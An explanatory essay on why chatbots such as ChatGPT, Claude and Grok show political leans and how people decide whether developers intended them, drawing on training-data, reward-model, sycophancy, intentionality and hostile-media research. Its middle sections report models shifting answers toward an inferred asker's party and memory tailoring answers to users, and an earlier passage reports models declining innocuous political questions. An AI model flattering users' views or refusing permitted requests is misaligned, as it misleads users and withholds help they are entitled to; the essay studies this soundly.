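# How People Explain Chatbot Bias and When They Blame Its Developers

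## Where a chatbot's lean comes from and the four ways people explain it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from patterns in large amounts of existing writing. People increasingly ask them about politics, and some of the answers favour one party or one side of an argument. Few users know how companies build these systems, so they explain a slanted answer with a folk theory, an informal idea of how the system works and why it behaves as it does. Whether they blame the company depends partly on which theory they choose.

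Less than two weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections, journalists at the broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. The chatbot began by crediting the Democrat, Sean McCann, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", according to *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026).

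Four people who read that might explain it in four different ways. The first concludes that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants Democrats to win and built the chatbot accordingly. This is the deliberate-design explanation, in which developers meant the chatbot to lean as it does. The second thinks OpenAI had another aim, perhaps detailed answers, and that the candidate with the longest plan online happened to benefit. This is a side-effect explanation, in which developers pursue some other aim (commonly safety or politeness) and the lean follows from it. The third blames the text that the model learned from, which she assumes was more favourable to Democrats. This is the training-data explanation. The fourth thinks that machines get things wrong and that the Republican might come out on top if he asked again. This is the error explanation, which treats the output as a malfunction or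 a chance result with no pattern behind it.

None of them is quite right. ChatGPT had cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that presents itself as a local news outlet. All 16 stories it had published were about McCann. The site belongs to a group of 37 that mostly promote Democrats, and NPR could not find out who runs them. Somebody presumably wanted that slant, but nothing in NPR's account indicates that OpenAI did.

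### How a lean gets into an answer

A developer begins by choosing which collections of web pages to train on and what to filter out of them. Outsiders cannot inspect the training text of most commercial chatbots, but the training text of a few models is public. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sorted about 1.4 million documents sampled from the data of three such models into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In the collections for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, only about one document in twenty leaned left or right. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The imbalance was larger in the smaller sets used for later training, in one case about six to one.

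The researchers then put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to the models and compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with the positions in the documents. The correlation averaged 0.88, but each correlation rests on only eight points, and for one of the three models it was not statistically significant. No one altered the data to see whether the answers would change, so the result supports the training-data explanation without proving it. Developers can now foresee the direction of a chatbot's lean, because the documents in all four pre-training collections favored the same side on the issues, even though some collections had been filtered more heavily than others. It is much harder to know in advance how far a different mix of text would move a chatbot's answers.

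After pre-training comes feedback tuning, in which ratings of answers by people or by other models shape how the chatbot responds. Typically the developer trains a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings, and then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the standard formula for the result. For two possible answers A and B to the same question, it implies:

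log-odds of A over B after tuning = log-odds before tuning + β × (score of A − score of B)

Here β sets how strongly the scores count. A lean can come from the scores or from the model's odds before tuning. If the reward model scores a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer equally, this idealised form of tuning leaves the earlier lean unchanged.

Developers choose the raters and write their instructions. According to Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the dominant explanation among researchers for the left lean of tuned models is that the raters' demographics built Western liberal values into them. But a lean can also appear when models are trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models this way on four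 collections of facts, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

This closely fits the side-effect explanation, since the aim was truth and the lean was a by-product. The lean on some topics might exist because left-leaning statements were true more often, but that is a less convincing explanation for labour unions, where the lean was especially strong and much of the dispute is about values, or for taxes, where the lean reversed. Fulay and colleagues also tested whether wording, such as more negations in false statements, could account for the lean. Wording seemed a plausible cause in only one of the four datasets, and they left the origin open.

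Christian and colleagues also found that a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built from, which developers may not know. When one developer trained two reward models on the same ratings, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores for "the greatest thing ever" to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" higher. The researchers repeated the comparison with their own reward models, holding data and settings constant, and the difference persisted. Love and freedom don't correspond to political parties, so the comparison doesn't measure partisan lean. But it does mean that a company choosing a base model for its performance can also acquire values it never examined.

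The system prompt is simpler. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. The developer writes every word, so a political instruction there would be very direct proof of design. An instruction to rely on established news outlets would have a less obvious effect, passing on whatever lean those outlets have. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton group points out that researchers often miss the system prompt because they send questions through an interface for programmers, which bypasses the consumer product's instructions and tools. OpenAI raised the same objection in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), after a test in which its model was forced to name one candidate per race and picked the Democrat in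 97% of answers. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish which way the missing instructions push the answers.

Developers also decide which questions the chatbot should decline. OpenAI said in 2023 that the workers who tuned ChatGPT trained it not to give opinions on controversial political questions. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a newsletter article from that period, tested the policy with 62 political statements. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and the older GPT-3.5 on 33, yet both answered directly about 80% of the time when the question demanded a multiple-choice option. The refusals therefore depended heavily on the form of the question. A model tuned to avoid controversy will also turn down some innocuous requests. If those mistakes fall more often on one side's topics, users on that side will see what looks like censorship, which the developer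 may not have noticed because nobody planned it.

The chatbot searches the web for anything recent. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same question about each of 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms, and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than one in ten sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to candidates' campaign pages, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Differences of that size come at least partly from how each company has set up its model and search tool, and either pattern could arise without a political motive. But campaign pages are partisan, and a chatbot that relies on them will repeat what candidates write about themselves.

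Here developers can foresee the general problem without knowing the particulars, because they do not control what others publish on a given day. Partisan groups have a strong incentive to write for chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit in which 48.2% of 168 election answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard, which conducted the audit, sells reliability labels for news sites and so has an interest in the result.

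The last source of a chatbot's lean is the user. A question can contain hints about who is asking, and ChatGPT also keeps a memory of earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked, and that 52% of the entries contained psychological insights about the user. Developers choose to build the memory and can expect it to change answers, since that is its purpose, but they do not choose the user's politics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) warn that users may not notice that answers are being tailored to them.

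### Answers that change with the asker

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much the asker affects the answers of six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views or expectations. The researchers kept the political questions the same and changed only the sentence before them. In one version the asker wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", in another the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, and the default version had no introduction.

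Their main measure used 500 survey questions on which American partisans disagree most. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers in real surveys.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the six models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

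All six models crossed to the Republican side of the midline when the asker claimed to be a conservative. The move to the right was about eight times as large as the move to the left, measured by the average distance between the model's answers and those of each party's supporters.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a question asked with no introduction already implies a left-leaning asker. When they had the models guess which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative. Asked to describe the likely asker, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic. This is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. The lean also hardly changed when the asker was "an ordinary American" or a retiree with a mail survey,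 so the baseline lean is real for a fair range of people who do not announce a party.

A rival reading is that "as a conservative Republican" works as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably happens to some extent, but argue that it isn't the full explanation because the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right. I would not put much weight on that argument.

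The correlation is based on only six models. Also, a model that starts further left would have to shift further to answer as a conservative when asked.

Real users rarely open with their party affiliation. To test ordinary accounts, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, between 31 October and 3 November 2026. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither model was told which answers had drawn on memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted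 the gap between answers in the same setting.

What remained was small, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained outright endorsements, both with memory on. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a passage from the project reporting that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The researchers attribute the shift mainly to what the answers emphasised and describe the figures as preliminary.

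That small average hides some large individual differences. For a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican most worried about drug prices, the score went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and chance variation may account for part of each gap. Still, if the two compared answers, the Republican could reasonably suspect the company of campaigning for Democrats, while the Democrat might think the chatbot had taken her concerns into account. Someone testing ChatGPT from a new account would have different evidence from either of them.

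### Cause, intent and responsibility

The four explanations can overlap. Choosing the training data is a decision, even when the developer chose it because it was plentiful. Accommodation to the user may be a side effect of feedback tuning, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A single answer can also be a fluke even if the chatbot leans on average, so error may explain one screenshot but not the chatbot's overall lean.

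What a developer knows also affects which explanation fits. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues could call the lean in their models unforeseen, but a developer who trains a model the same way now has been warned. Suppose a company measures a left lean before release, knows roughly where it came from, and releases the chatbot anyway. The lean started in the training data, but the company chose to leave it in the product, which puts it somewhere between accident and design. That choice may be defensible. Ceron and colleagues do not ask for equal amounts of left and right text, since they think real political neutrality is impossible. A developer who does correct the lean is also shaping the chatbot's politics on purpose, so the deliberate-design explanation is true of the corrected chatbot, even though it leans less.

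Much of the argument about chatbot bias mixes up four questions: whether a chatbot has a political lean, what caused it, whether anyone intended it, and who is responsible. Even the first is hard to answer. Debevc and colleagues gave a standard political questionnaire to eight models in 300 variations of wording, language and format. On average, most models scored as left-leaning and libertarian, but their scores changed with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. Random answers average out at the centre, so a weak model can look moderate when it is barely responding to the questions.

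Measuring a chatbot's lean well does not identify its cause, because training text, ratings and search results can all push the same way. Knowing the cause does not establish intent either. Törnberg and Schimmel note that people often take a measured left lean as evidence that developers built their own preferences into the system. To attribute intent, we also need evidence that someone wanted the outcome and acted to bring it about. Comparisons between companies help only a little. In a Washington Post test that Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* summarises, OpenAI's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini mostly presented both sides. The difference suggests that developers can make their models answer differently, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted. Rater instructions, system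 prompts and internal test results would be much better evidence of that.

Responsibility does not depend on intent in the same way. People routinely hold a company responsible for harm it could have foreseen and prevented, and the Michigan answer tests how far that goes. Although OpenAI did not write the Kalamazoo Beacon's stories, it built a product that searches the open web and summarises what it finds. NewsGuard had warned about partisan lookalikes about a month before NPR asked its question, and Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same network of sites. Someone can believe that nobody at OpenAI wanted to help McCann and still think the company should have caught the problem.

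## Theories of why people see intent behind a machine's output

To blame OpenAI for the Michigan answer, a reader has to think about the company that built ChatGPT, and not everyone does. According to one line of research, people respond to the machine itself and give little thought to anyone behind it. Other theories explain why people who do think of the company so readily conclude that it intended the result.

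### The machine or its maker

Source orientation is whether users treat the machine itself, or the people behind it, as the one speaking to them. Researchers began studying it because people in 1990s experiments seemed to be polite to computers. They might have been responding to the computer itself as a social actor, or they might have had a person in mind, such as the programmer, which would make their politeness unsurprising.

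Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested these two ideas against each other. In their first study, all participants interacted with a computer in the same way, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people already have the programmer in mind when they use a computer, the two groups should have responded alike, but their responses differed. A second study replaced the programmer with a hypothetical "networker", and the groups differed again. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information.

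For chatbots, this predicts that users will treat a slanted answer as ChatGPT's own opinion, much as they would with an acquaintance, unless something reminds them of OpenAI. Some people do talk about chatbots this way. After a month of conversations with a chatbot called Day, a participant in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) said, "It has a mind of its own." According to the paper, users can know that a company engineered the system and still engage with it as a human-like companion.

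There is reason to doubt that the result carries over to a product sold under a company's name. The broader theory behind it, that people treat computers as social actors, now has less support for ordinary computers. In a 1994 experiment with ten people in each group, a computer tutored people and praised its own performance. People rated it higher when they filled in the questionnaire on that same computer than on an identical one next door (5.6 against 4.5 out of 10). Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found a rating of 5.7 in both groups.

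Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new to people. Chatbots are arguably still new, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the theory to apply to them for that reason. Heyselaar also suggests that the null result may have occurred because people used to cloud services assumed that the two computers shared data and were polite to both. This replication tested politeness, and no one has yet run a similar replication of the programmer experiment.

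Sundar and Nass's finding may not apply to chatbots, because they studied computers that people sat in front of, while a chatbot runs on a company's servers. A 2011 study by Hong and Sundar, summarised in the encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors*, found that people using cloud services focused on the service provider instead of the machine when evaluating the system. Solomon and Wash (2014) offer a way to reconcile the two results in *Human-What Interaction?*. An internet service involves software, engineers, companies and advertisers, and users can attend to only some of them at any moment. Someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe may think only of ChatGPT, then think of OpenAI when the subject turns to a Senate race. Political coverage encourages this shift, such as a Fox News report that media watchdogs were pointing to AI executives' ties to the Democratic Party.

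People can apparently like a machine while resenting the company that made it. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass describes redesigning Clippy, Microsoft's unpopular animated office assistant, to act angry and offer to send Microsoft a complaint when its help failed. All 25 people who tried this version loved it. Blame may even shift from the machine to the people behind it, since participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) who mentioned the developer or user when justifying their judgments blamed the machine less.

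### What people count as intentional

A user who does have the company in mind still has to decide whether it meant the lean. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied how ordinary people make this kind of judgment in 1997. By their account, people call an action intentional when the agent:

- wants an outcome (desire)
- thinks the action will lead to it (belief)
- decides to perform the action (intention)
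- knows what they are doing while they do it (awareness)
- can bring the outcome about reliably (skill)

When Malle and Knobe asked people to define "intentionally", the definitions mentioned everything on this list except skill. But skill mattered when people judged specific cases. If a novice aims at the bullseye and hits it by luck, most of us would hesitate to say she hit it intentionally, even though she wanted to.

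The idea that people share a concept of intentionality has held up well. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications of the first 1997 study, with 46 and 817 people. Participants largely agreed on which behaviours were intentional, and giving them a definition made no difference to their ratings. The replications confirm this agreement, but not the five-part list, which came from the later studies.

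The list separates the four explanations for a chatbot's lean fairly clearly. Deliberate design has all five parts. If the lean is a side effect, the developer may foresee it and be aware of it but does not want it. If it comes from training data, the developer may not have foreseen it, and if it is an error, the developer neither foresaw nor wanted it. Skill also matters, though less obviously, because developers control a system prompt far more precisely than the effects of training text. Someone who knows this should be slower to see intent in a lean that came from training.

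The list also implies that a company did not intentionally produce a bias it knew about and merely tolerated, but Knobe soon found that people can judge such a side effect intentional.

### The chairman who did not care

In Knobe (2003), *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, 78 people in a Manhattan park read a short story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. About half of the people read a nearly identical version in which the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

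Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In both cases he foresaw the effect without wanting it, so both should be judged the same way under the five-part list. Knobe wrote that it had been "too hasty" to conclude, as he and Malle had earlier, that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about.

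To test whether this was limited to companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When the lieutenant's order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done that intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agent 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame might lead them to see the effect as intentional, although a correlation cannot show which comes first.

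The samples were small, but the asymmetry is one of the more reliable findings. *The Dual Process model*, a 2025 paper, describes it as highly robust across scenarios, age groups and personality traits. The gap looks smaller when people answer on a scale. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) scored language models from 0 to 10 and compares them with human averages of 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. People are evidently unsure about the good effects, and yes-or-no answers don't show that uncertainty.

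The chairman in Knobe's story could easily be the head of an AI company. An engineer tells him that a new round of feedback tuning will make the chatbot safer and will also make it lean left. He replies that he doesn't care about the lean and just wants a safe product. A Republican reader will probably see the lean as a harm, while a Democratic reader may see it as a benefit, or at least as harmless. If disliking the lean affects judgments of intent the way harm did in Knobe's story, Republicans will call the lean intentional more often than Democrats will, even though both have read the same account of the boss's motives. The pattern should reverse for a right lean.

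This would make the side-effect explanation a risky defence for a company. "We were aiming for safety and knew that this might happen" is meant to deny intent, but it puts the company in the chairman's position.

The weak point in that prediction is the step from harm to dislike, because nearly everyone thinks harming the environment is bad, but people disagree about whether a political lean is. Whether the step holds depends on why the asymmetry exists, which researchers dispute. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) treats the asymmetry as one case of people's general tendency to infer an intentional agent when they see suffering, and to infer more intent when an outcome is bad. On that view, people should infer intent behind a slanted answer mainly when they think it has harmed someone. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*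 (2015) used behavioural and neural evidence to argue that emotion drives judgments of intent for bad effects, while a sense of what is statistically normal leads people to deny intent for good ones. But *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (2017) argues that emotion does not drive the effect.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises Uttich and Lombrozo's account, in which breaking a norm affects whether people see an action as intentional, whether or not the norm is moral. This changes the prediction for chatbots, because many people think a chatbot should be neutral. A Democrat who holds that view would see a pro-Democratic answer as breaking a norm, and might call it intentional despite enjoying it.

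Knobe's readers also know that the chairman foresaw the outcome, because the vice-president tells him what will happen. Users of real chatbots have to guess what the developer knew. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people will conclude if they think OpenAI had no idea its chatbot leaned left.

### Partisans watching the same broadcast

So far we have assumed that the chatbot's output really does lean to one side. The hostile media effect, the tendency of opposing partisans to each see the same coverage as biased against their own side, gives reason to doubt that too.

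In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Sixty-eight of the students were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and the rest were neutral or had mixed feelings. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7.

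The two groups disagreed about the programmes' content as well as their fairness. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. When Vallone and colleagues controlled for what the students thought the programmes had contained, a large difference in perceived bias remained. Partisans therefore seem both to take in different content and to judge it by different standards. For example, someone convinced that the truth is entirely on one side will regard an even-handed report as a distortion.

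The students also thought that the editors' personal views were opposed to their own. Vallone and colleagues describe both sides as believing that the slant was "the intended result of hostile bias". These television viewers gave the deliberate-design explanation long before today's chatbots existed.

The theory predicts that committed Republicans will see a chatbot's balanced answer about abortion or immigration as left-leaning, that committed Democrats will see it as right-leaning, and that each group will infer the developer's politics from it. Political knowledge should not prevent this, since within both camps, the students who considered themselves better informed about the conflict saw more bias against their side.

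However, in pilot studies with supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election, Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either man. In a telephone survey of 160 voters just before the election, 66% considered the media fair, though 89% of those who saw a bias thought it ran against their own candidate. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics may be more like the surveyed voters than the student activists.

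Television also showed everyone the same programme, whereas chatbots tend to shift towards the user's politics. A conservative who has made her views plain may therefore get an answer with little in it to resent. The effect should be stronger when people judge an answer that someone else obtained, such as a screenshot on social media.

### What one slanted answer can prove

People can also disagree about intent without any of these biases, simply because they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to see how much one answer ought to change:

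probability of an explanation after the answer = (probability before × chance of such an answer if the explanation is true) ÷ overall chance of such an answer

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real chatbot. Ruth distrusts technology companies, and Omar has worked with messy datasets. Both see the same left-leaning answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example includes only three explanations, and Ruth and Omar agree on how likely each one makes such an answer.

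| Explanation | Chance of a left-leaning answer | Ruth before | Ruth after | Omar before | Omar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | 60% | 60% | 67% | 10% | 13% |
| Training data | 50% | 30% | 28% | 60% | 67% |
| Error | 30% | 10% | 6% | 30% | 20% |

For Ruth, the overall chance of such an answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.54. Design accounts for 0.36 of that, so the probability she gives to design is now 0.36 ÷ 0.54, or 67%. The same steps give Omar 0.06 ÷ 0.45, or 13%. Both have moved slightly towards design, and they are about as far apart as before. The answer was only 1.2 times as likely under design as under training data, and evidence that weak does little to change prior beliefs.

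Asking a chatbot the same question again helps people judge intent less than they might expect. Researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 campaign and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). Repetition on that scale can rule out chance, but a chatbot will lean consistently whether a company slanted it on purpose or it absorbed the slant from text. If repetition eliminates error and favours neither of the other explanations, Ruth ends up 71% confident that the slant was designed, and Omar 17%.

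A leaked instruction would be far more informative. Suppose a system prompt telling the chatbot to favour Democrats would surface 20% of the time if the lean were deliberate, and only 0.1% of the time otherwise, through forgery or misunderstanding. Starting from the figures in the table, Omar's probability that the lean was deliberate would rise from 13% to 97% and Ruth's would pass 99%, so they would nearly agree. But if fakes were common enough to raise the 0.1% figure to 5%, Omar's would reach only 38%.

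A sudden change in a chatbot's answers is also useful evidence of intent, because training text does not change overnight. The think tank Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. It is hard to attribute a shift to training data when it follows the owner's public complaints within days. The cause is less clear when the shift coincides with a new model, since developers change many things at once in an update.

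Asking a chatbot for the case for and against each party's candidate, in the same words, helps to check whether one answer was harsh because the chatbot leans or because that candidate had a worse record. Varying who asks can also provide evidence about motive. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's test sided with Republicans when a conservative asked, and a company trying to win votes for Democrats would have little reason to build a chatbot that does this. That is some evidence against a deliberate lean, although a company could want its chatbot to lean and also fail to stop it from flattering users.

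Ruth and Omar moved in the same direction, but real people may not. In a 1979 experiment that Vallone and colleagues describe, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same pair of studies, with mixed results on whether it deters crime. The two groups ended up further apart, having noticed a study's flaws mainly when they disliked its findings. In terms of the example, they disagreed about the second column of the table.

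### Where the theories conflict

A harmful outcome may affect users' judgments of intent differently depending on whether they are thinking of the machine or the company. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people generally blamed artificial agents about as much as humans or corporations. But when an artificial agent caused harm, participants blamed it less and thought it had known less than when it took the same kind of risk and caused no harm. The chairman experiment would suggest the opposite. A user who thinks of ChatGPT as the speaker might therefore decide that it did not know what it was doing, which is close to the error explanation, while a user who thinks of OpenAI might see intent in the same answer.

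The hostile media effect and the side-effect account make different predictions about how people judge an answer that favours their side. Both predict that Republicans will see intentional bias in an answer that leans mildly left by most measures, so Republicans' reactions cannot distinguish the theories. If the hostile media effect is strong, committed Democrats should find the same answer neutral or even tilted against them. If the side-effect account is right, they can notice the left lean but will call it an accident. In the research that Harrison (2025) summarises, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left lean, which a pure hostile media effect would not predict.

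Bayes' rule and the side-effect experiment suggest different explanations for why people disagree about intent. Ruth and Omar are trying to work out what caused the lean, and good enough evidence would lead them to agree. Knobe's story told readers what the chairman knew and wanted, so they had no such facts left to find out. Two people could likewise agree that OpenAI foresaw a left lean and was indifferent to it, but still disagree about whether OpenAI slanted the chatbot intentionally.

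Researchers can try to avoid the influence of moral judgment by asking what the company wanted instead of whether it acted intentionally. Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, argue that people's use of "intention" follows their beliefs about the agent's state of mind, while "intentionally" also reflects their moral view of the act. But moral views may affect judgments of intention too. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, cites studies in which people more often said that the chairman had intended the outcome, and even that he had been in favour of it, when the outcome was harmful, although he had said in both versions that he did not care.

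## What people say in interviews and focus groups

Users of real chatbots can only guess at a developer's motives, and some researchers have asked them how they guess. The method comes from research on social media, where users also had to guess why they saw some posts and not others.

### Guessing at a hidden filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015). An algorithm chose which posts each person saw, but 25 of the 40 did not know this and thought their feed included everything their friends posted. If they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Participants also often thought a friend had decided to exclude them.

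These users inferred a motive from a pattern, but they attributed it to the wrong party because they did not know an algorithm was involved. Chatbot users could make a similar mistake. Someone who has never heard of feedback tuning cannot blame it for a slanted answer, and may instead blame the company's political opinions, which are a much more familiar explanation.

The other 15 knew about the filter. Twelve of them had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others, and had suspected that Facebook was choosing which posts to show. Those who had not known were surprised and angry at first. The researchers then showed them two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with only the posts Facebook had shown. The anger often subsided once people could see what the filter hid, and by the end most were satisfied with their feeds.

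The same group described ten folk theories of the Facebook feed in *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), again from interviews with 40 users. Some people thought the feed depended on how much they interacted with each friend. Others thought Facebook was trying to balance different types of friends or content. Another theory was that the selection was random, which is close to the error explanation. In the balancing theory, Facebook has a deliberate but harmless aim, so people can believe that a company designed an outcome without thinking badly of the company.

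A folk theory can also be much vaguer than these. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one sorted by relevance. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, analysed 102,827 tweets from the protest that followed. They classified about 10,000 by hand and trained software on those to classify the rest. In most of the theories they found, "the algorithm" was an outside force that would change Twitter, with no account of how it would work. Tweets are short, which may explain some of the vagueness, but these users also had no pattern to explain, since Twitter had not made the change. They mainly objected to losing something they had come to expect.

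DeVito and colleagues count assumptions about a system's consequences as folk theories, even when they include no mechanism. So a person who calls ChatGPT "woke" may be expressing a folk theory without knowing how the chatbot got that way. They also found that people with more specific theories tended to have more specific complaints. A company can answer a complaint about its choice of raters more easily than an objection to algorithms in general.

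### When the company denies it

Shadowbanning is when a platform demotes someone's posts without telling them. For *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) interviewed 17 Instagram influencers about it and studied posts, blogs and videos from their community. Her title repeats a 2020 statement by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. Many influencers did not believe such denials but had trouble disproving them. The magazine article *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* explains that users often cannot tell whether a platform has demoted their posts or the posts are just unpopular.

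According to EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning* (2022), platforms have offered innocent explanations such as technical glitches, posts that fail to engage people, and chance. They typically deny shadowbanning by using the word in its original 2001 sense, while users are complaining about demotion by algorithms. Yet most platforms admit that they reduce the visibility of some posts. Gillespie notes in *Do Not Recommend* (2022) that YouTube and Facebook have been the most open about this and call it their "borderline content" policy. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that shadowbanning is less risky for a platform than removing posts, because it is hard to detect or confirm. The influencers' general suspicion was therefore reasonable, even if some were wrong about their own accounts.

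Cotter calls the platforms' behaviour "black box gaslighting". A platform can use its position as the recognised authority on its own algorithms to make users doubt what they have worked out for themselves. The term fits a company that denies criticism it knows is right, but not one that denies it honestly, and users can't easily tell the difference.

A platform's denial alone is weak evidence that it doesn't secretly demote posts, because it would probably deny doing so whether or not it did. The same is true when an AI company says it never meant its chatbot to be biased, unless it also provides evidence that outsiders can check.

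### Libraries and black boxes

Research on how chatbot users explain bias is more recent. For *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023), Wang, Song and colleagues searched two large collections of computing and language research in August 2023, then followed up references. They found only 15 studies that asked people about their experience of language models and dealt with bias or a related concern.

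In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople about how chatbots work. Participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it uses that knowledge, what the chatbot is like, and what users should expect from it. They formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying things out on the chatbot, and comparing it to familiar objects.

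Each of these methods could lead someone to a different explanation of a slanted answer. A person who takes "machine learning" literally might think that the machine picked up its politics without anyone choosing them. Someone who asks the same question several times and keeps getting the same slant will probably rule out an error. When people compare the chatbot to something else, their explanation depends on what they compare it to.

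An interviewee in India told the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, that a chatbot is "nothing but a library". In this comparison, the chatbot only collects information that people have stored. This makes it easy to attribute bias to the training data, since a library can hold bad books, and to forget that developers choose that data, much as librarians choose books.

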